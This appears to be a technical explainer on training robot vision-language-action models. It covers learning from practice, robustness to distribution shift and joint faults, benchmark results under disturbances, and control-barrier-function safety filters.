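Executing actions in chunks and training on a wider range of demonstrations limit how fast errors grow. A robot that practises also gets data on its own errors, but someone or something has to judge which of its actions were good, because a policy that copied all its own rollouts would repeat its mistakes.

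A person can supply the right action by taking over, as in DAgger. Physical Intelligence argues that this works for obvious mistakes but helps less with speed and fine detail, since people don't always intervene at the right moment or with the best correction. Learning from success and failure has a different difficulty, called credit assignment, which is working out which actions caused the result. For example, a robot that picks up the handled filter of an espresso machine at a bad angle may struggle to insert it half a minute later because of that earlier grasp.

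The company's method, RECAP, combines corrections with RL. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026), in *π∗0.6*, the conference paper on the method, describe these steps:

1. **Learn to judge progress.** A network called a value function learns to predict from the camera images and the instruction how many steps remain until the task is done. Failed attempts receive a large penalty. The first training set contains tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many tasks and robots.
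2. **Label the actions.** The software compares the prediction before a group of actions with the prediction afterwards. The difference, after subtracting the time spent, is the advantage. Actions above a threshold set for each task count as positive and the others as negative.
3. **Train the VLA with the labels.** The VLA receives the label as part of its text input and learns from good and bad actions alike. In use, the input always asks for positive actions.
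4. **Prepare for one task.** The team fine-tunes the VLA on demonstrations of that task, all labelled positive.
5. **Practise.** The robot attempts the task many times. A person records whether each attempt succeeded, and in some attempts an expert takes over to correct mistakes.
6. **Retrain on everything.** The value function and then the VLA train on the demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and the corrections. Corrections always count as positive. Both networks start again from their general pretrained versions, which keeps them from drifting over repeated rounds.

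Suppose the value function predicts 3,000 remaining steps, or one minute at the robot's 50 commands per second. If the prediction falls to 2,900 over the next 50 steps, the advantage is 100 − 50 = +50. If the robot instead grips the filter badly and the prediction rises to 3,400, the advantage is −400 − 50 = −450. The label can therefore mark the grasp as bad before the insertion fails, provided the training data included enough such grasps for the value function to detect the problem.

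### What practice achieved

Amin and colleagues tested the resulting model, π∗0.6, on a two-armed robot that made espresso, assembled cardboard boxes and folded laundry. They compared it with two earlier models from the company, with π∗0.6 before any training on the specific task, and with π∗0.6 after fine-tuning on demonstrations alone. The last comparison best isolates the effect of practice.

On espresso and a varied set of laundry, practice more than doubled throughput (successful completions per hour) and roughly halved the failure rate. The final success rate was above 90% on every task except the varied laundry. On T-shirts and shorts, the robot already succeeded almost every time after training on the demonstrations, so practice mainly made it faster.

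In its announcement, the company claims a larger improvement for espresso than the paper does, saying that the success rate itself more than doubled. With a final rate above 90%, failures would have fallen by at least a factor of five.

The amount of practice was modest. For T-shirts and shorts, four robots collected 300 attempts in each of two rounds without human corrections, and throughput rose by 50%. In each round, box assembly used 600 unaided attempts and 360 with corrections. Its throughput fell after the first round and doubled in the second. At the end, the robot folded and labelled boxes within the ten-minute limit in about 90% of attempts, and most failures came from running out of time.

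In another test, the team laid a T-shirt flat in a position from which the earlier policy often folded it with the collar facing the wrong way. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. This shows that practice can remove a known fault, though the test used only that starting position.

Two older RL methods trained on the same laundry data had much lower throughput than RECAP. A version of RECAP that left out the robot's own attempts also did worse than the full method, which suggests corrections alone were not enough.

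Amin and colleagues report 13 hours of continuous espresso making, while the announcement describes drinks made from 5:30 in the morning to 11:30 at night, a span of 18 hours. In other runs, robots handled 50 unfamiliar laundry items in a new home and 59 boxes for a chocolate factory. These runs show that the robots could keep working for long periods, but an uninterrupted run may still include failed attempts. For example, at a success rate of 90% per box, the chance of 59 successes in a row is 0.2%.

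### Practising the last millimetre

RECAP retrains the whole VLA after each batch of attempts, which took an average of about 200 hours per round on a high-end graphics processor. In March 2026, Physical Intelligence presented a faster method for the short phases of a task that need the most precision. The company's paper *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) gives the example of lining up an electric screwdriver with a tiny screw. The task requires an accuracy of less than 1 mm, but the tip is about 10 cm from the robot's grip, so an error of one degree at the wrist moves the tip by almost 2 mm.

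The method first trains the VLA to compress its internal representation of the scene into a small summary, called the RL token, and then keeps the VLA fixed. A small network receives the summary and the VLA's proposed actions and learns to adjust those actions, while a critic network estimates how well each adjustment works. Both networks are small enough to update hundreds of times a second on the robot. Training penalises large departures from the VLA's proposal unless the critic predicts an improvement, so the VLA acts much like the control prior in Cheng's method. During training, the software sometimes hides the proposal so that the small network can't just copy it.

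The company tested the method on driving the screw, fastening a zip tie, and plugging in an Ethernet cable and a power cord. The method made the most precise phases up to three times faster. For the Ethernet cable, the robot needed 15 minutes of practice data. After training, half of its insertions were faster than any in the human demonstrations, and its median insertion time fell from 228 time steps to 66, compared with 146 for a person steering the robot. But the Ethernet and power-cord figures cover only the insertion, after the robot had picked up the plug.

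### Humanoid's target and its measurements

The company Humanoid aims for a success rate of 99.9% at human speed or faster. It reports lower measured results with KinetIQ Ascend, which trains VLAs by RL on real robots around the clock.

| Task | Success before practice | Success after | Throughput | Robot time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handing bottles to a person | 80% | 98% | up 85% | about 3 days |
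| Lifting totes with both arms | 77.6% | 98.9% | 122 to 279 an hour | about 4 days |
| Moving bearing rings to a conveyor | 60% of grasps | 67% of grasps | 291 to 412 an hour | about 5 days |

At 279 successful totes an hour and a success rate of 98.9%, the robot fails about three times an hour, or once every 19 minutes. Before practice it failed about 35 times an hour. At the target rate and the same speed, it would fail once every three and a half hours. To reach that target, Humanoid still has to eliminate about ten of every eleven failures.

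The company says it has "line of sight" to the target because the success rate on a real robot has so far followed the same curve as in simulation, where it reaches 100%. The agreement is encouraging, but the last failures on a real robot may come from worn parts or unusual objects that the simulator doesn't include.

Humanoid guarded against the common error of mistaking easier surroundings for learning. In about 10% of training episodes, the robot ran the original policy instead of the current one. In one run, the average reward rose from about 0.6 to 0.75, but the original policy's reward rose just as much, so the surroundings had become easier and the robot had learned nothing. Comparing the reward only with the policy's score on the first day would have made the rise look like an improvement.

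Practice also created a new form of compounding error. To keep movements smooth, Humanoid's policy begins each chunk by copying the end of the previous one. RL rewarded only the actions the robot carried out, so nothing kept the copying accurate. Small copying errors became part of the next input and grew from chunk to chunk. As a result, an idle arm slowly drifted out of position, and training could break down. Humanoid stopped the drift by adding a penalty for inaccurate copying.

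### Limits of practice

The robots had practised the tasks on which they achieved high success rates. By contrast, Physical Intelligence's 52% success rate on Holson's first household challenges came from fine-tuning on demonstrations, according to Understanding AI. The result was published in December 2025 under the name "Robot Olympics". It is consistent with the company's remark that demonstrations alone can easily get a robot to succeed half of the time. The tasks differed from those in the RECAP tests, so practice may not account for the whole gap.

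Even a 90% success rate per subtask is low for a longer job. If a household chore consists of 20 subtasks and each succeeds 90% of the time without retries, the robot finishes the chore in 12% of attempts. At 98.9% per subtask, it finishes in 80%. According to Understanding AI, current models are not yet reliable enough to string together tens or hundreds of different subtasks. Théophile Gervet, president of the robotics start-up Genesis AI, told the outlet that robotics companies should concentrate on skills lasting five to ten minutes and that he expects general AI companies to solve long-term planning. Better planning would help a robot choose its next step, but the robot would still have to carry out each step successfully.

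Practice also takes human work. In the RECAP experiments, people judged every attempt by criteria such as the quality of a fold, put the objects back for the next attempt and sometimes corrected the robot. Learning to insert the Ethernet cable took two hours, of which 15 minutes were practice and the rest went to resets and other overhead. Humanoid ran RL only on the picking stage of its bearing-ring task, where software could assign the reward. A robot learning to tidy a living room would need someone to judge each result and mess up the room before the next attempt.

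It is also unclear how far the gains carry over to other tasks. Amin and colleagues trained a separate version of π∗0.6 for each task and tested it in the setting where it had practised. Humanoid offers some evidence of wider benefits. Its robot practised handovers only with water bottles, yet its throughput with cylindrical snack cans rose by 40%. Throughput with small, soft bags rose by only 13%, partly because the robot was already good at handling them and partly because they require a grip it had never practised.

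## What happens when the world differs from training

A robot trained in one kitchen may have to work in another with different plates and lighting, and after a year of work its joints no longer move as they did when new. Roboticists call a difference between the conditions of training and use "distribution shift".

A distribution shift comes from outside the policy and can be present from the first step, unlike compounding errors, where the policy's own mistakes carry the robot into unfamiliar states. The shift may change the dynamics, so that the same command has a different result. It may also change the robot's inputs, so that the same situation looks different to the camera or the same request is worded differently.

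### Contact, friction, delay and wear

A policy trained in simulation faces different dynamics as soon as it runs on a real robot, because no simulator reproduces the robot exactly. This mismatch is called the simulation gap. Engineers have good equations for an arm moving through empty air, but most problems start when the arm touches something.

The force between a fingertip and a mug is zero until they touch, then rises steeply. If the contact has a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre, an error of 1 mm in the simulated position changes the force by 10 newtons, about the weight of a litre of milk. Simulators advance in small time steps, often about a millisecond long, and an impact between hard objects can be shorter than one step. Designers therefore approximate contact, for example with a stiff spring that lets two objects overlap slightly.

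Friction adds a threshold that a push must exceed to move an object. A robot that pushes a 1 kg box with 5 newtons will move it if the coefficient of friction is 0.50, but not if it is 0.52. A little dust or moisture can change the coefficient by more than that.

Delay matters because the robot keeps moving between taking a camera image and acting on it. At half a metre per second, an arm travels 5 cm in 100 milliseconds. Engineers can measure the average delay and add it to the simulator, but the actual delay varies with the load on the robot's computer.

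Wear changes the robot after the engineers have measured it. Gears loosen, lubricant ages and rubber fingertips become smooth, so a simulator that matched the robot in January may no longer match it in June.

### How far a wrong model can mislead

The simulation lemma, a standard result in RL theory, limits how much an inaccurate model can distort a policy's expected return. If the reward for each step lies between 0 and 1, then

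|J_real(π) − J_sim(π)| ≤ γε / (1 − γ)²

Here ε bounds the model's error per step. For any state and action, the simulated and real probabilities of reaching any set of next states differ by at most ε.

With γ = 0.99, the factor 1/(1 − γ)² is 10,000, so a model with an error of 0.001 per step can produce an estimate of a policy's value that is off by up to 9.9 on a scale of 100. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) comes from the roughly 100 steps at which the model can be wrong, and the other from the reward the robot can lose after an error. Ross and Bagnell's bound for imitation, T²ε, has the same form, with T in place of 1/(1 − γ).

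If each policy's simulated score is within some bound of its real score, the policy that scores best in simulation can still fall short of the best real one by up to twice that bound, because the simulator may overrate the first and underrate the second. Training also tends to find policies that score well because of the simulator's errors. For example, if simulated fingers can sink slightly into a mug, a grip that relies on this will score well in simulation but fail on a real mug.

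The lemma covers the worst case, and in many tasks errors do less harm. It also gives no useful limit for a deterministic simulator whose positions are always slightly off, because every step then counts as completely wrong. The harm in that case depends on the size of each error and whether it grows or fades, as with continuous actions in imitation learning.

### Three remedies and what they cost

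Robust RL prepares for a whole set of possible models, called the uncertainty set U, and looks for the policy with the best result in the worst of them:

max over π of [ min over M in U of J_M(π) ]

Robustness can make a robot slower. For example, a robot that carries trays along a corridor must be able to stop within half a metre. Its highest safe speed is √(2μgd), where μ is the coefficient of friction between wheels and floor, g is 9.81 m/s² and d is the stopping distance. The table shows how a robust policy's speed changes as the set of possible floors grows.

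| Friction values in the set | Highest safe speed | Time for a 20-metre corridor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 only | 2.2 m/s | 9 seconds |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 2.0 m/s | 10 seconds |
| 0.2 to 0.6 | 1.4 m/s | 14 seconds |
| 0.1 to 0.6 | 1.0 m/s | 20 seconds |

Only the lowest value in the set affects the speed. If the floor is always dry, with a friction of 0.5, the robot in the last row takes more than twice as long as necessary on every trip. If the set also included a floor with almost no friction, the best policy would be not to move.

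Many robust RL algorithms are even more pessimistic than this because they let the worst-case model change from one step to the next, which keeps the calculation manageable. The robot then prepares for a floor that turns slippery exactly when it brakes.

Domain randomization trains a policy on many simulated worlds and maximises the average result. This makes the policy less cautious but may allow rare disasters. Suppose 1% of the simulated floors have a friction of 0.1, the rest have 0.5, and the robot can't tell which it is on. Driving fast saves 11 seconds per trip and causes a crash on one trip in 100. The policy with the best average therefore drives fast unless the penalty for a crash is equivalent to at least about 1,100 seconds of lost time. Automatic domain randomization, which OpenAI used for its robot hand, widens the range of simulated conditions as the policy improves but still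 optimises an average.

Adaptation avoids part of this conflict by letting the robot detect the conditions it is in. The tray robot could measure how much its wheels slip when it pulls away, then drive at 2.2 m/s on a dry floor and 1.0 m/s on a wet one. OpenAI's robot hand learned to adapt in a similar way, using its memory. However, the robot needs evidence before it can adapt, and the dry first metres of a corridor give it no evidence of a puddle at the far end. Its estimate can also be wrong, and if it mistakes a wet floor for a dry one, it will drive too fast.

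### Stiff and locked joints

Faults in the robot's body test adaptation, since the policy has to work with an arm that no longer responds normally to its commands. In *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults*, Jo, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated faults in one joint at a time on a seven-joint arm. They locked the joint, restricted its range of movement, or multiplied its friction by 150 to 300. The tasks came from LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate.

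With all joints working, π₀.₅ succeeded in 96.6% of rollouts. With one joint locked, its average success rate fell to 48.4%, but the rate varied widely by joint. It was 85% or more with joint 4 or 5 locked (counting from zero at the base), 5% with joint 3 locked and zero with joint 1 locked. Joint 1 moves the arm up and down, and many of the tasks are impossible without it.

The friction results are better evidence of a weakness in the policy, because a stiff joint can still reach every position. At 300 times the normal friction, the success rate averaged 55.1%. It is unclear how much real wear this corresponds to.

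RobustVLA, a method that trains a VLA on disturbed actions, images and instructions, reached 47.5% with a locked joint, slightly less than the ordinary policy. A likely reason the training did not help is that random errors partly cancel, while a locked joint pushes the hand off course in a consistent way. A hundred errors of 1 mm typically add up to about 1 cm if their directions are random, but to 10 cm if they are all in the same direction. Jo and colleagues also released the joint partway through a rollout. The longer it had been locked, the less often the policy recovered, even though the arm now worked normally.

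J-PARC compensates for a faulty joint with a small network that corrects the commands of an unchanged vision-language-action (VLA) model. The network infers which joint is faulty from the last six steps of joint movement and adjusts the commanded hand movement. To collect training data, the researchers ran each task from the same starting point with a healthy arm and with a locked joint. The network learned to steer the hand back whenever it strayed more than 2 cm from the healthy arm's path.

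J-PARC raised π₀.₅'s average success with a locked joint from 48.4% to 55.2% and left its performance with a healthy arm unchanged. It recovered only about a seventh of the success lost to the locked joint, partly because some tasks are impossible with that joint locked. Although the team trained J-PARC only on locked joints, it also raised success with stiff joints by 4 to 5 percentage points. A bigger limitation is that J-PARC needs a successful reference run of every task, and a home robot will face tasks for which nobody has recorded one.

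Jo and colleagues then had a real WidowX arm pick up and place a bowl, with joint 4 or 5 locked. The ordinary policy failed in every trial, and the corrected one succeeded in most. They chose these joints because locking the others made the task nearly impossible or risked damaging the arm, so the hardware test covers only the milder faults.

### Changed images, instructions and commands

Most tests of VLAs change the robot's inputs rather than its body. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models on 40 LIBERO tasks with 22 kinds of disturbance, each at three strengths. Ten affect the camera images, four the instruction, three the robot's readings of its own position, three its commands, and two the objects in the scene. Each model ran 200 rollouts without disturbances and 13,200 with one disturbance each.

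| Model | Success, undisturbed | Success, disturbed | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| π₀.₅ | 97.0% | 62.7% | 65% |
| TBD-VLA | 95.5% | 59.5% | 62% |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 95.0% | 57.4% | 60% |
| AVA-VLA | 95.0% | 49.7% | 52% |
| CogACT | 94.0% | 58.3% | 62% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 92.5% | 48.6% | 53% |
| UniVLA | 79.0% | 39.7% | 50% |

The first five models have nearly the same undisturbed scores, but their disturbed scores differ by up to 13 points. CogACT rises from fifth place to third, and AVA-VLA drops from joint third to fifth, so someone choosing between these two by their undisturbed scores would pick the less robust one.

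Masking 10% to 40% of the image reduced success the most, leaving the models with an average of a third of their undisturbed success. Errors in the reported position of the hand were the next most harmful, and the models kept 39%. With delayed commands they kept 48% on average, and at the longest delay, five control steps, no model kept more than 45%. Dropping up to a fifth of the commands harmed every model less than delaying them.

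Some disturbances harmed certain models much more than others. Adding one irrelevant clause to the instruction reduced OpenVLA-OFT's success rate to 0.5% and AVA-VLA's to 1.5%, while the other five models kept at least 60% of theirs. When the robot had no readings of its own position, TBD-VLA succeeded in 0.5% of rollouts and π₀.₅ in 70.5%. A model's average over all disturbances would therefore be a poor guide to how well it handles a particular one, such as long instructions from users.

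### Why the mildest changes cost so much

The overall drop in this test is hard to trust because larger changes did not consistently cause larger drops. JPEG compression at quality 90 is almost invisible to a person, yet it lowered π₀.₅'s success rate from 97% to 74.5%. The smallest change in brightness lowered it to 74%, and the largest to 74.5%. One extra object on the table lowered it to 75.5%, but five lowered it only to 93%. Each figure comes from 200 rollouts, so chance is unlikely to explain gaps of this size.

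Results on a second benchmark, LIBERO-Plus, add to the doubt. The benchmark varies object layout, camera viewpoint, the arm's starting posture, instruction wording, lighting, background and sensor noise. Higham, Izzo and colleagues (2026) ran π₀.₅ on it in *Is Success All You Need?*, and changes in lighting lowered the model's score by 0.2 to 5.5 points, depending on the group of tasks. In Chen and colleagues' test, the mildest change in brightness lowered it by 23 points.

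The disturbed rollouts in LIBERO-MOR may therefore differ from the undisturbed ones in some other way that lowers π₀.₅'s success by about 20 points whatever the disturbance. If so, the disturbances themselves lowered its success by an average of about 14 points, not 34. Because this other difference would affect all the disturbed rollouts, it would distort comparisons between disturbances less. The ranking of occlusion as worst is therefore more trustworthy than the size of the overall loss.

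Across the four groups of LIBERO-Plus tasks, π₀.₅ had an average success rate of 98% without changes and 86% with them. VLANeXt, an open-source model whose developers chose its design partly by its LIBERO-Plus score, fell from 96% to 77%. Higham and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT on only one group, where its success rate fell from 98% to 68%, and to 21% when the arm started in a different posture.

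π₀.₅ had its lowest average success rate, 69%, when the camera viewpoint changed. The reason may be that objects then appear in different places in the image. If a camera one metre from a cup turns by 5 degrees, the cup appears where an object almost 9 cm to the side would have appeared in training. A policy that has learned to turn image positions directly into arm movements will reach for the wrong place.

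### Several changes at once

A robot that moves to a new kitchen faces a new viewpoint, new lighting and new objects at once. If each of the three changes alone reduced a policy's success rate to 70% of its original value, and their effects were independent, all three together would reduce it to 34%. The real figure could be lower, because a policy that copes with poor light by relying on a familiar layout can't do that when the layout changes too.

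*VLA-GAUGE* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve vision-language-action models on combined disturbances in simulation. The researchers sorted 33 adjustable properties into three categories: what the camera sees, where things are, and how the robot carries out its commands. They measured the effect of each property on the two strongest models, then selected three combinations and applied them to 270 scenes. A model scores 100 if it performs as well with the disturbances as without them. The models averaged 9.3 overall, with an average of 16.5 when the combination came from one category and 2.9 when it spanned all three.

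These numbers describe severe conditions. The selection favoured combinations that hurt both reference models' performance as much as possible without reducing it to zero, and used the settings to which those models were most sensitive. Conditions in an ordinary kitchen would rarely be this severe. The results show that some combinations defeat nearly every current VLA, but they don't measure how often a robot will meet one.

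Xiao and colleagues built some of their undisturbed scenes from the kinds of objects and layouts in LIBERO's training data, and others with new objects, layouts or instructions. Without further training, the twelve models averaged 32.9% success on the first kind and 7.2% on the second. One of them, SimpleVLA-RL, has a published success rate of 99.1% on LIBERO but reached only 8.0% over all the scenes. π₀.₅ did best, with 57.0%. A model can therefore score almost perfectly on LIBERO and still rarely succeed at new versions of similar tasks.

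### Successful runs that go badly

Success rates measure only whether the object ends up in the right place. In one rollout that Higham and colleagues illustrate, π₀.₅ had to move a bowl to a plate after a change of camera angle. It dropped the bowl on the way, picked it up again and finished the task. LIBERO recorded a success, although a real porcelain bowl could have broken when it was dropped.

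Higham and colleagues looked for such effects by comparing only successful rollouts, with and without disturbances. They measured duration, the length of the hand's path, how much the gripper opened and closed, and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. The table shows the results for a changed camera angle on one group of tasks.

| Model | Success rate | Duration | Average jerk of the hand | Gripper movement |
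|---|---|---|---|---|
| π₀.₅ | 69.7% | +22.5% | +24.1% | +37.8% |
| VLANeXt | 68.0% | +4.2% | +3.2% | +2.5% |

The success rates are nearly the same, but π₀.₅'s successful runs became much slower and jerkier. Jerky movement wears out a robot and is harder for people nearby to anticipate. The additional gripper movement may mean repeated grasps or drops, but Higham and colleagues did not count these events.

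Lower speed also reduces how much work gets done. In the table, π₀.₅'s success rate is 29% lower than its undisturbed rate of 98.8%. If all its attempts, including the failed ones, also took 22.5% longer, it would complete about 42% fewer tasks per hour.

Across 63 combinations of model, disturbance and task group, conditions that lowered the success rate more also tended to make the successful runs slower and rougher, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.56. These correlations are too weak to infer a robot's behaviour from its success rate. Disturbances also made some successful runs less alike. When the camera angle changed, the typical variation in π₀.₅'s gripper movement more than quadrupled.

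### Thirty unfamiliar homes

A trial in real homes tests every kind of shift at once. In September 2026, the humanoid robot maker Figure reported testing Helix 2.5, its latest robot model, in 30 homes the robot had not seen before. The success rate was 56%, compared with 9% for a version trained without the company's data on human behaviour.

That data is part of Figure's long-running *Project Go-Big*, which set out to record people pursuing ordinary goals in a wide range of buildings, with help from Brookfield, a property company with more than 100,000 homes. An earlier version of Helix learned from human video alone to navigate cluttered rooms in response to spoken or written requests.

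The comparison with the 9% version is the most useful result because it suggests that recordings of people can prepare a robot for homes it has never visited. That fits Generalist's finding that recordings of people at work help a model learn new tasks. But the company ran the trial itself, and a robot that fails 44% of the time would need constant help.

Testing in only thirty homes also limits the precision of the success rate, however many attempts the robot made in each. In the extreme case where the robot either always succeeds or always fails in a given home, the 95% margin of error would be about 18 percentage points either way. We can still conclude that the human data helped, but we can't tell whether the robot would succeed in four homes out of ten or in seven.

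The policies in the 2024 scaling study did better in new rooms, at about 90%, but each was trained on only one task.

### What robustness training gains

A policy that fails on blurred images or garbled instructions can be trained on them. Xie, Yan and colleagues (2026) did this in two stages in *STRONG-VLA*. The first stage exposed a VLA to increasingly severe disturbances, starting with the instructions and then the images. The second returned to undisturbed data to restore the policy's precision. The team kept some kinds of disturbance out of training to test whether the benefit carried over to them.

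The table gives average success rates in simulation for OpenVLA, an older VLA. The middle column shows the results of ordinary one-stage training on a mixture of disturbed and undisturbed data.

| Disturbance | Before | One-stage training | STRONG-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, kinds in training | 47.1% | 65.6% | 68.1% |
| Instructions, new kinds | 44.9% | 52.7% | 55.8% |
| Images, kinds in training | 47.0% | 51.1% | 51.3% |
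| Images, new kinds | 68.6% | 67.4% | 68.6% |

Most of the improvement came from exposure to the disturbances, since one-stage training achieved nearly as much. The order of training added at most about 3 points. Without disturbances, OpenVLA's performance fell by 1 point, while that of another model, π₀, rose by almost 3.

About half of the benefit of training on disturbed instructions extended to new kinds of disturbance. OpenVLA-OFT gained far more when the instruction also mentioned irrelevant objects, with its success rate rising from about 2% to 63.5%. The benefit of training on disturbed images did not extend to new kinds at all, even though they were similar to the old ones. The training data contained noisy images, and the test used noise that changed over time.

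The strength of a disturbance can matter as much as its kind. STRONG-VLA and RobustVLA each mainly protected against the disturbances used in their training. With mild random noise in the images, OpenVLA trained with STRONG-VLA succeeded 65% of the time. In a separate comparison with stronger noise, it succeeded 1% of the time, while RobustVLA, which had trained on stronger noise, reached 60.9%. With altered colours, STRONG-VLA succeeded 69.3% of the time and RobustVLA 38.1%.

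VLA-GAUGE found that fine-tuning π₀.₅ on a combination of disturbances helped it handle that combination more than fine-tuning on single disturbances did. Fine-tuning on scenes with one selected combination at varying settings raised its score on that combination in new scenes by 31.8 points. Fine-tuning on LIBERO-Plus data, in which disturbances occur one at a time, raised it by only 10.9 points, despite using more successful demonstrations. All twelve models had originally failed in the eleven test scenes, so the gains are little evidence of how much fine-tuning would help in easier conditions.

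J-PARC is a partial exception, since it was trained on locked joints but also helped with stiff ones. Both faults make the hand lag behind its commands, and J-PARC measures that lag directly. This suggests that a correction carries over better when it responds to a fault's effect than when it depends on the policy having seen each cause in advance. But one study of a few tasks is weak evidence for a general rule, and nobody has shown the same for camera images.

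### From simulated tests to real robots

Nearly all the robustness figures above come from simulation, where a team can run thousands of rollouts. Xie and colleagues also tested some of their disturbances on a real arm, using OpenVLA-OFT. The arm had two tasks, putting a cube on a plate and putting a carrot in a bowl, with ten trials of each task under each condition. The table compares the pooled results from both tasks with the simulated success rates for disturbances with the same names.

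| Condition | Simulation, before training | Simulation, after | Real arm, before | Real arm, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | 96.5% | 95.8% | 18 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Misleading text before the instruction | 1.5% | 86.3% | 1 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Gibberish after the instruction | 93.0% | 96.5% | 1 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Altered colours | 94.5% | 95.8% | 6 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Rotated image | 95.3% | 96.5% | 11 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

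Both in simulation and on the real arm, misleading text defeated the untrained model and training helped. But gibberish and altered colours, which seemed harmless in simulation, caused most trials on the real arm to fail. The tasks differed between the two settings, and the strength of the disturbances may have differed too.

Pooling the results also hides a difference between the tasks. After training, the robot succeeded in all 20 trials of the carrot task with disturbed text, but in only 4 of 20 trials of the cube task. A benefit measured on one task may therefore be almost absent on another, even with the same robot and the same disturbance.

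The joint-fault study also gives reason for caution about simulated results. With joint 4 or 5 locked in simulation, π₀.₅ still succeeded at least 85% of the time, but on the real arm it failed every time. The two arms differ, so the joint numbers don't correspond, but anyone who saw only the simulated results would have expected a mild problem.

In these studies, and in OpenAI's comparison of two block-turning policies, simulated scores were often too optimistic and sometimes did not indicate which policy would work better on the robot. Simulation is still useful for finding failures, because it takes little effort and helps developers see where to look for problems. Successes in simulation are much less informative, and confirming them requires trials on the robot. Ten trials per condition can reveal a collapse in performance, but a policy that fails 10% of the time will pass all ten about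 a third of the time.

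## Safety filters that override the learned controller

Tests can show that a policy is dangerous, but they don't stop it from acting dangerously. Subtracting a large penalty from the reward for each collision doesn't prevent the first one, because an RL algorithm can learn from the penalty only after the robot has hit something. Cheng regards this as the fundamental problem with model-free approaches to safety, because a robot without a model has to do something unsafe to learn that it is unsafe.

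Because serious accidents are rare, most batches of training rollouts contain none, and the penalty has no effect in those batches, however large it is. Some algorithms treat safety as a constraint instead of a penalty, but Cheng notes that these algorithms also achieve safety only approximately, and only after a period of learning.

A safety filter sits between the policy and the motors. It uses a model of the robot's motion to predict where each proposed action leads, and replaces an unsafe action with a nearby safe one, so the robot doesn't need to have an accident first. The filter leaves safe actions unchanged, whereas CORE-RL, Cheng's method for reducing training variance, always mixes in a control prior.

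### Control barrier functions

Cheng's filters use a control barrier function (CBF), h(s), which assigns a number to every state. The safe set is all states with h(s) ≥ 0. For a robot driving towards a wall, h can be the distance to the wall in metres.

A filter that only checked whether the next state was safe might let the robot race up to the wall and notice too late that it can't stop. The CBF condition therefore limits how fast h can fall from one step to the next:

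h(sₜ₊₁) ≥ (1 − η) h(sₜ)

The designer chooses η between 0 and 1. If the robot starts in a safe state and satisfies the condition at every step, then after t steps h is at least (1 − η)ᵗ times its starting value, so h never becomes negative. With η = 0, the robot can never move closer to the wall. With η = 1, the condition only requires the next state to be safe.

Suppose the robot is 1 m from the wall, η is 0.2 and each step lasts 0.1 seconds. The next distance must be at least 0.8 m, so the robot may advance at most 0.2 m, a speed of 2 m/s. At 0.5 m from the wall, it may advance at most 0.1 m, or 1 m/s. If it starts at 1 m and always drives at the limit, it is still about 11 cm from the wall after ten steps.

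At each step the filter looks for the smallest correction c to the policy's action a:

minimise ‖c‖² so that the action a + c satisfies the CBF condition and the motor limits

At a distance of 1 m, the filter corrects a proposed speed of 3 m/s by −1 m/s and leaves a proposed 1.5 m/s unchanged. When h is a linear function of the state and the action has a linear effect on the next state, finding the correction is a quadratic program, a type of problem that a computer can solve fast enough to run at every step.

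The guarantee holds only if every safe state has at least one permitted action that satisfies the condition. In the example, the robot has to slow from 2 m/s to 1.6 m/s within one step, a deceleration of 4 m/s². It can brake that hard on a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.5 but not on one with 0.2. For a robot that brakes slowly, h has to depend on speed as well as distance.

When no permitted action satisfies the condition, Cheng's filter picks the one with the smallest shortfall. If that shortfall never exceeds 1 cm per step, even slightly outside the safe set, the robot strays at most 1 cm/η, or 5 cm, beyond the boundary.

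### A margin for unknown motion

The filter's predictions depend on a model of the robot, which may be inaccurate. Cheng divides the robot's motion into a part that an engineer can write down and an unknown remainder, which he estimates with a Gaussian process. This statistical method uses measurements from similar states to predict the remainder's mean and standard deviation σ in a new state. After every step, the software subtracts the modelled motion from the actual motion and stores the difference as a new measurement. σ is small near states the robot has visited often and large elsewhere.

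The filter then adds the mean to its prediction and subtracts a multiple of σ as a safety margin. Suppose the mean is zero and σ is 0.03 m. With a margin of two standard deviations, the robot at 1 m may plan to advance only 0.2 − 0.06 = 0.14 m, at a speed of 1.4 m/s. The table shows how the speed limit depends on the distance and on σ.

| Distance to the wall | Exact model | σ = 0.01 m | σ = 0.03 m |
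|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 2.0 m/s | 1.8 m/s | 1.4 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 1.0 m/s | 0.8 m/s | 0.4 m/s |
| 0.3 m | 0.6 m/s | 0.4 m/s | 0 |
| 0.1 m | 0.2 m/s | 0 | back away at 0.4 m/s |

With σ at 3 cm, the robot can't plan to go closer than 30 cm to the wall. As it collects measurements and σ falls to 1 cm, the limit shrinks to 10 cm. The filter therefore keeps the robot farthest from the wall at the start of training, when it has the fewest measurements.

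If the errors are Gaussian and the margin is two standard deviations, the robot advances further than the filter allowed for in about 2.3% of steps. One such step 1 m from the wall does no harm, but several in a row close to the wall might. The designer can widen the margin to meet a stricter safety threshold δ, provided that the Gaussian model is still accurate for such rare errors.

### How a filter distorts learning

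A filter can protect a robot during training, but it also interferes with learning. A policy gradient algorithm raises the probability of actions that the policy proposed in rollouts with high rewards. If the policy proposes 3 m/s and the filter reduces this to 2 m/s, the reward results from moving at 2 m/s, but the algorithm credits the proposal of 3 m/s, which the robot never carried out. Proposals of 4 or 5 m/s would have earned the same reward, so the reward doesn't favor safe proposals over unsafe ones.

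Cheng's method, RL-CBF, which first appeared in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks* (2019), makes earlier corrections part of the policy:

1. In the first round, the network proposes 3 m/s and the filter adds −1 m/s.
2. In the second round, the software adds this −1 m/s to whatever the updated network outputs. If the output is still 3 m/s, the proposal is now 2 m/s.
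3. The filter checks the new proposal and adds another correction if it is still unsafe.
4. Each later round includes the corrections from all earlier ones.

The learner searches for better actions near the safe action that the robot took. As its proposed actions become safe, the filter needs to correct them less.

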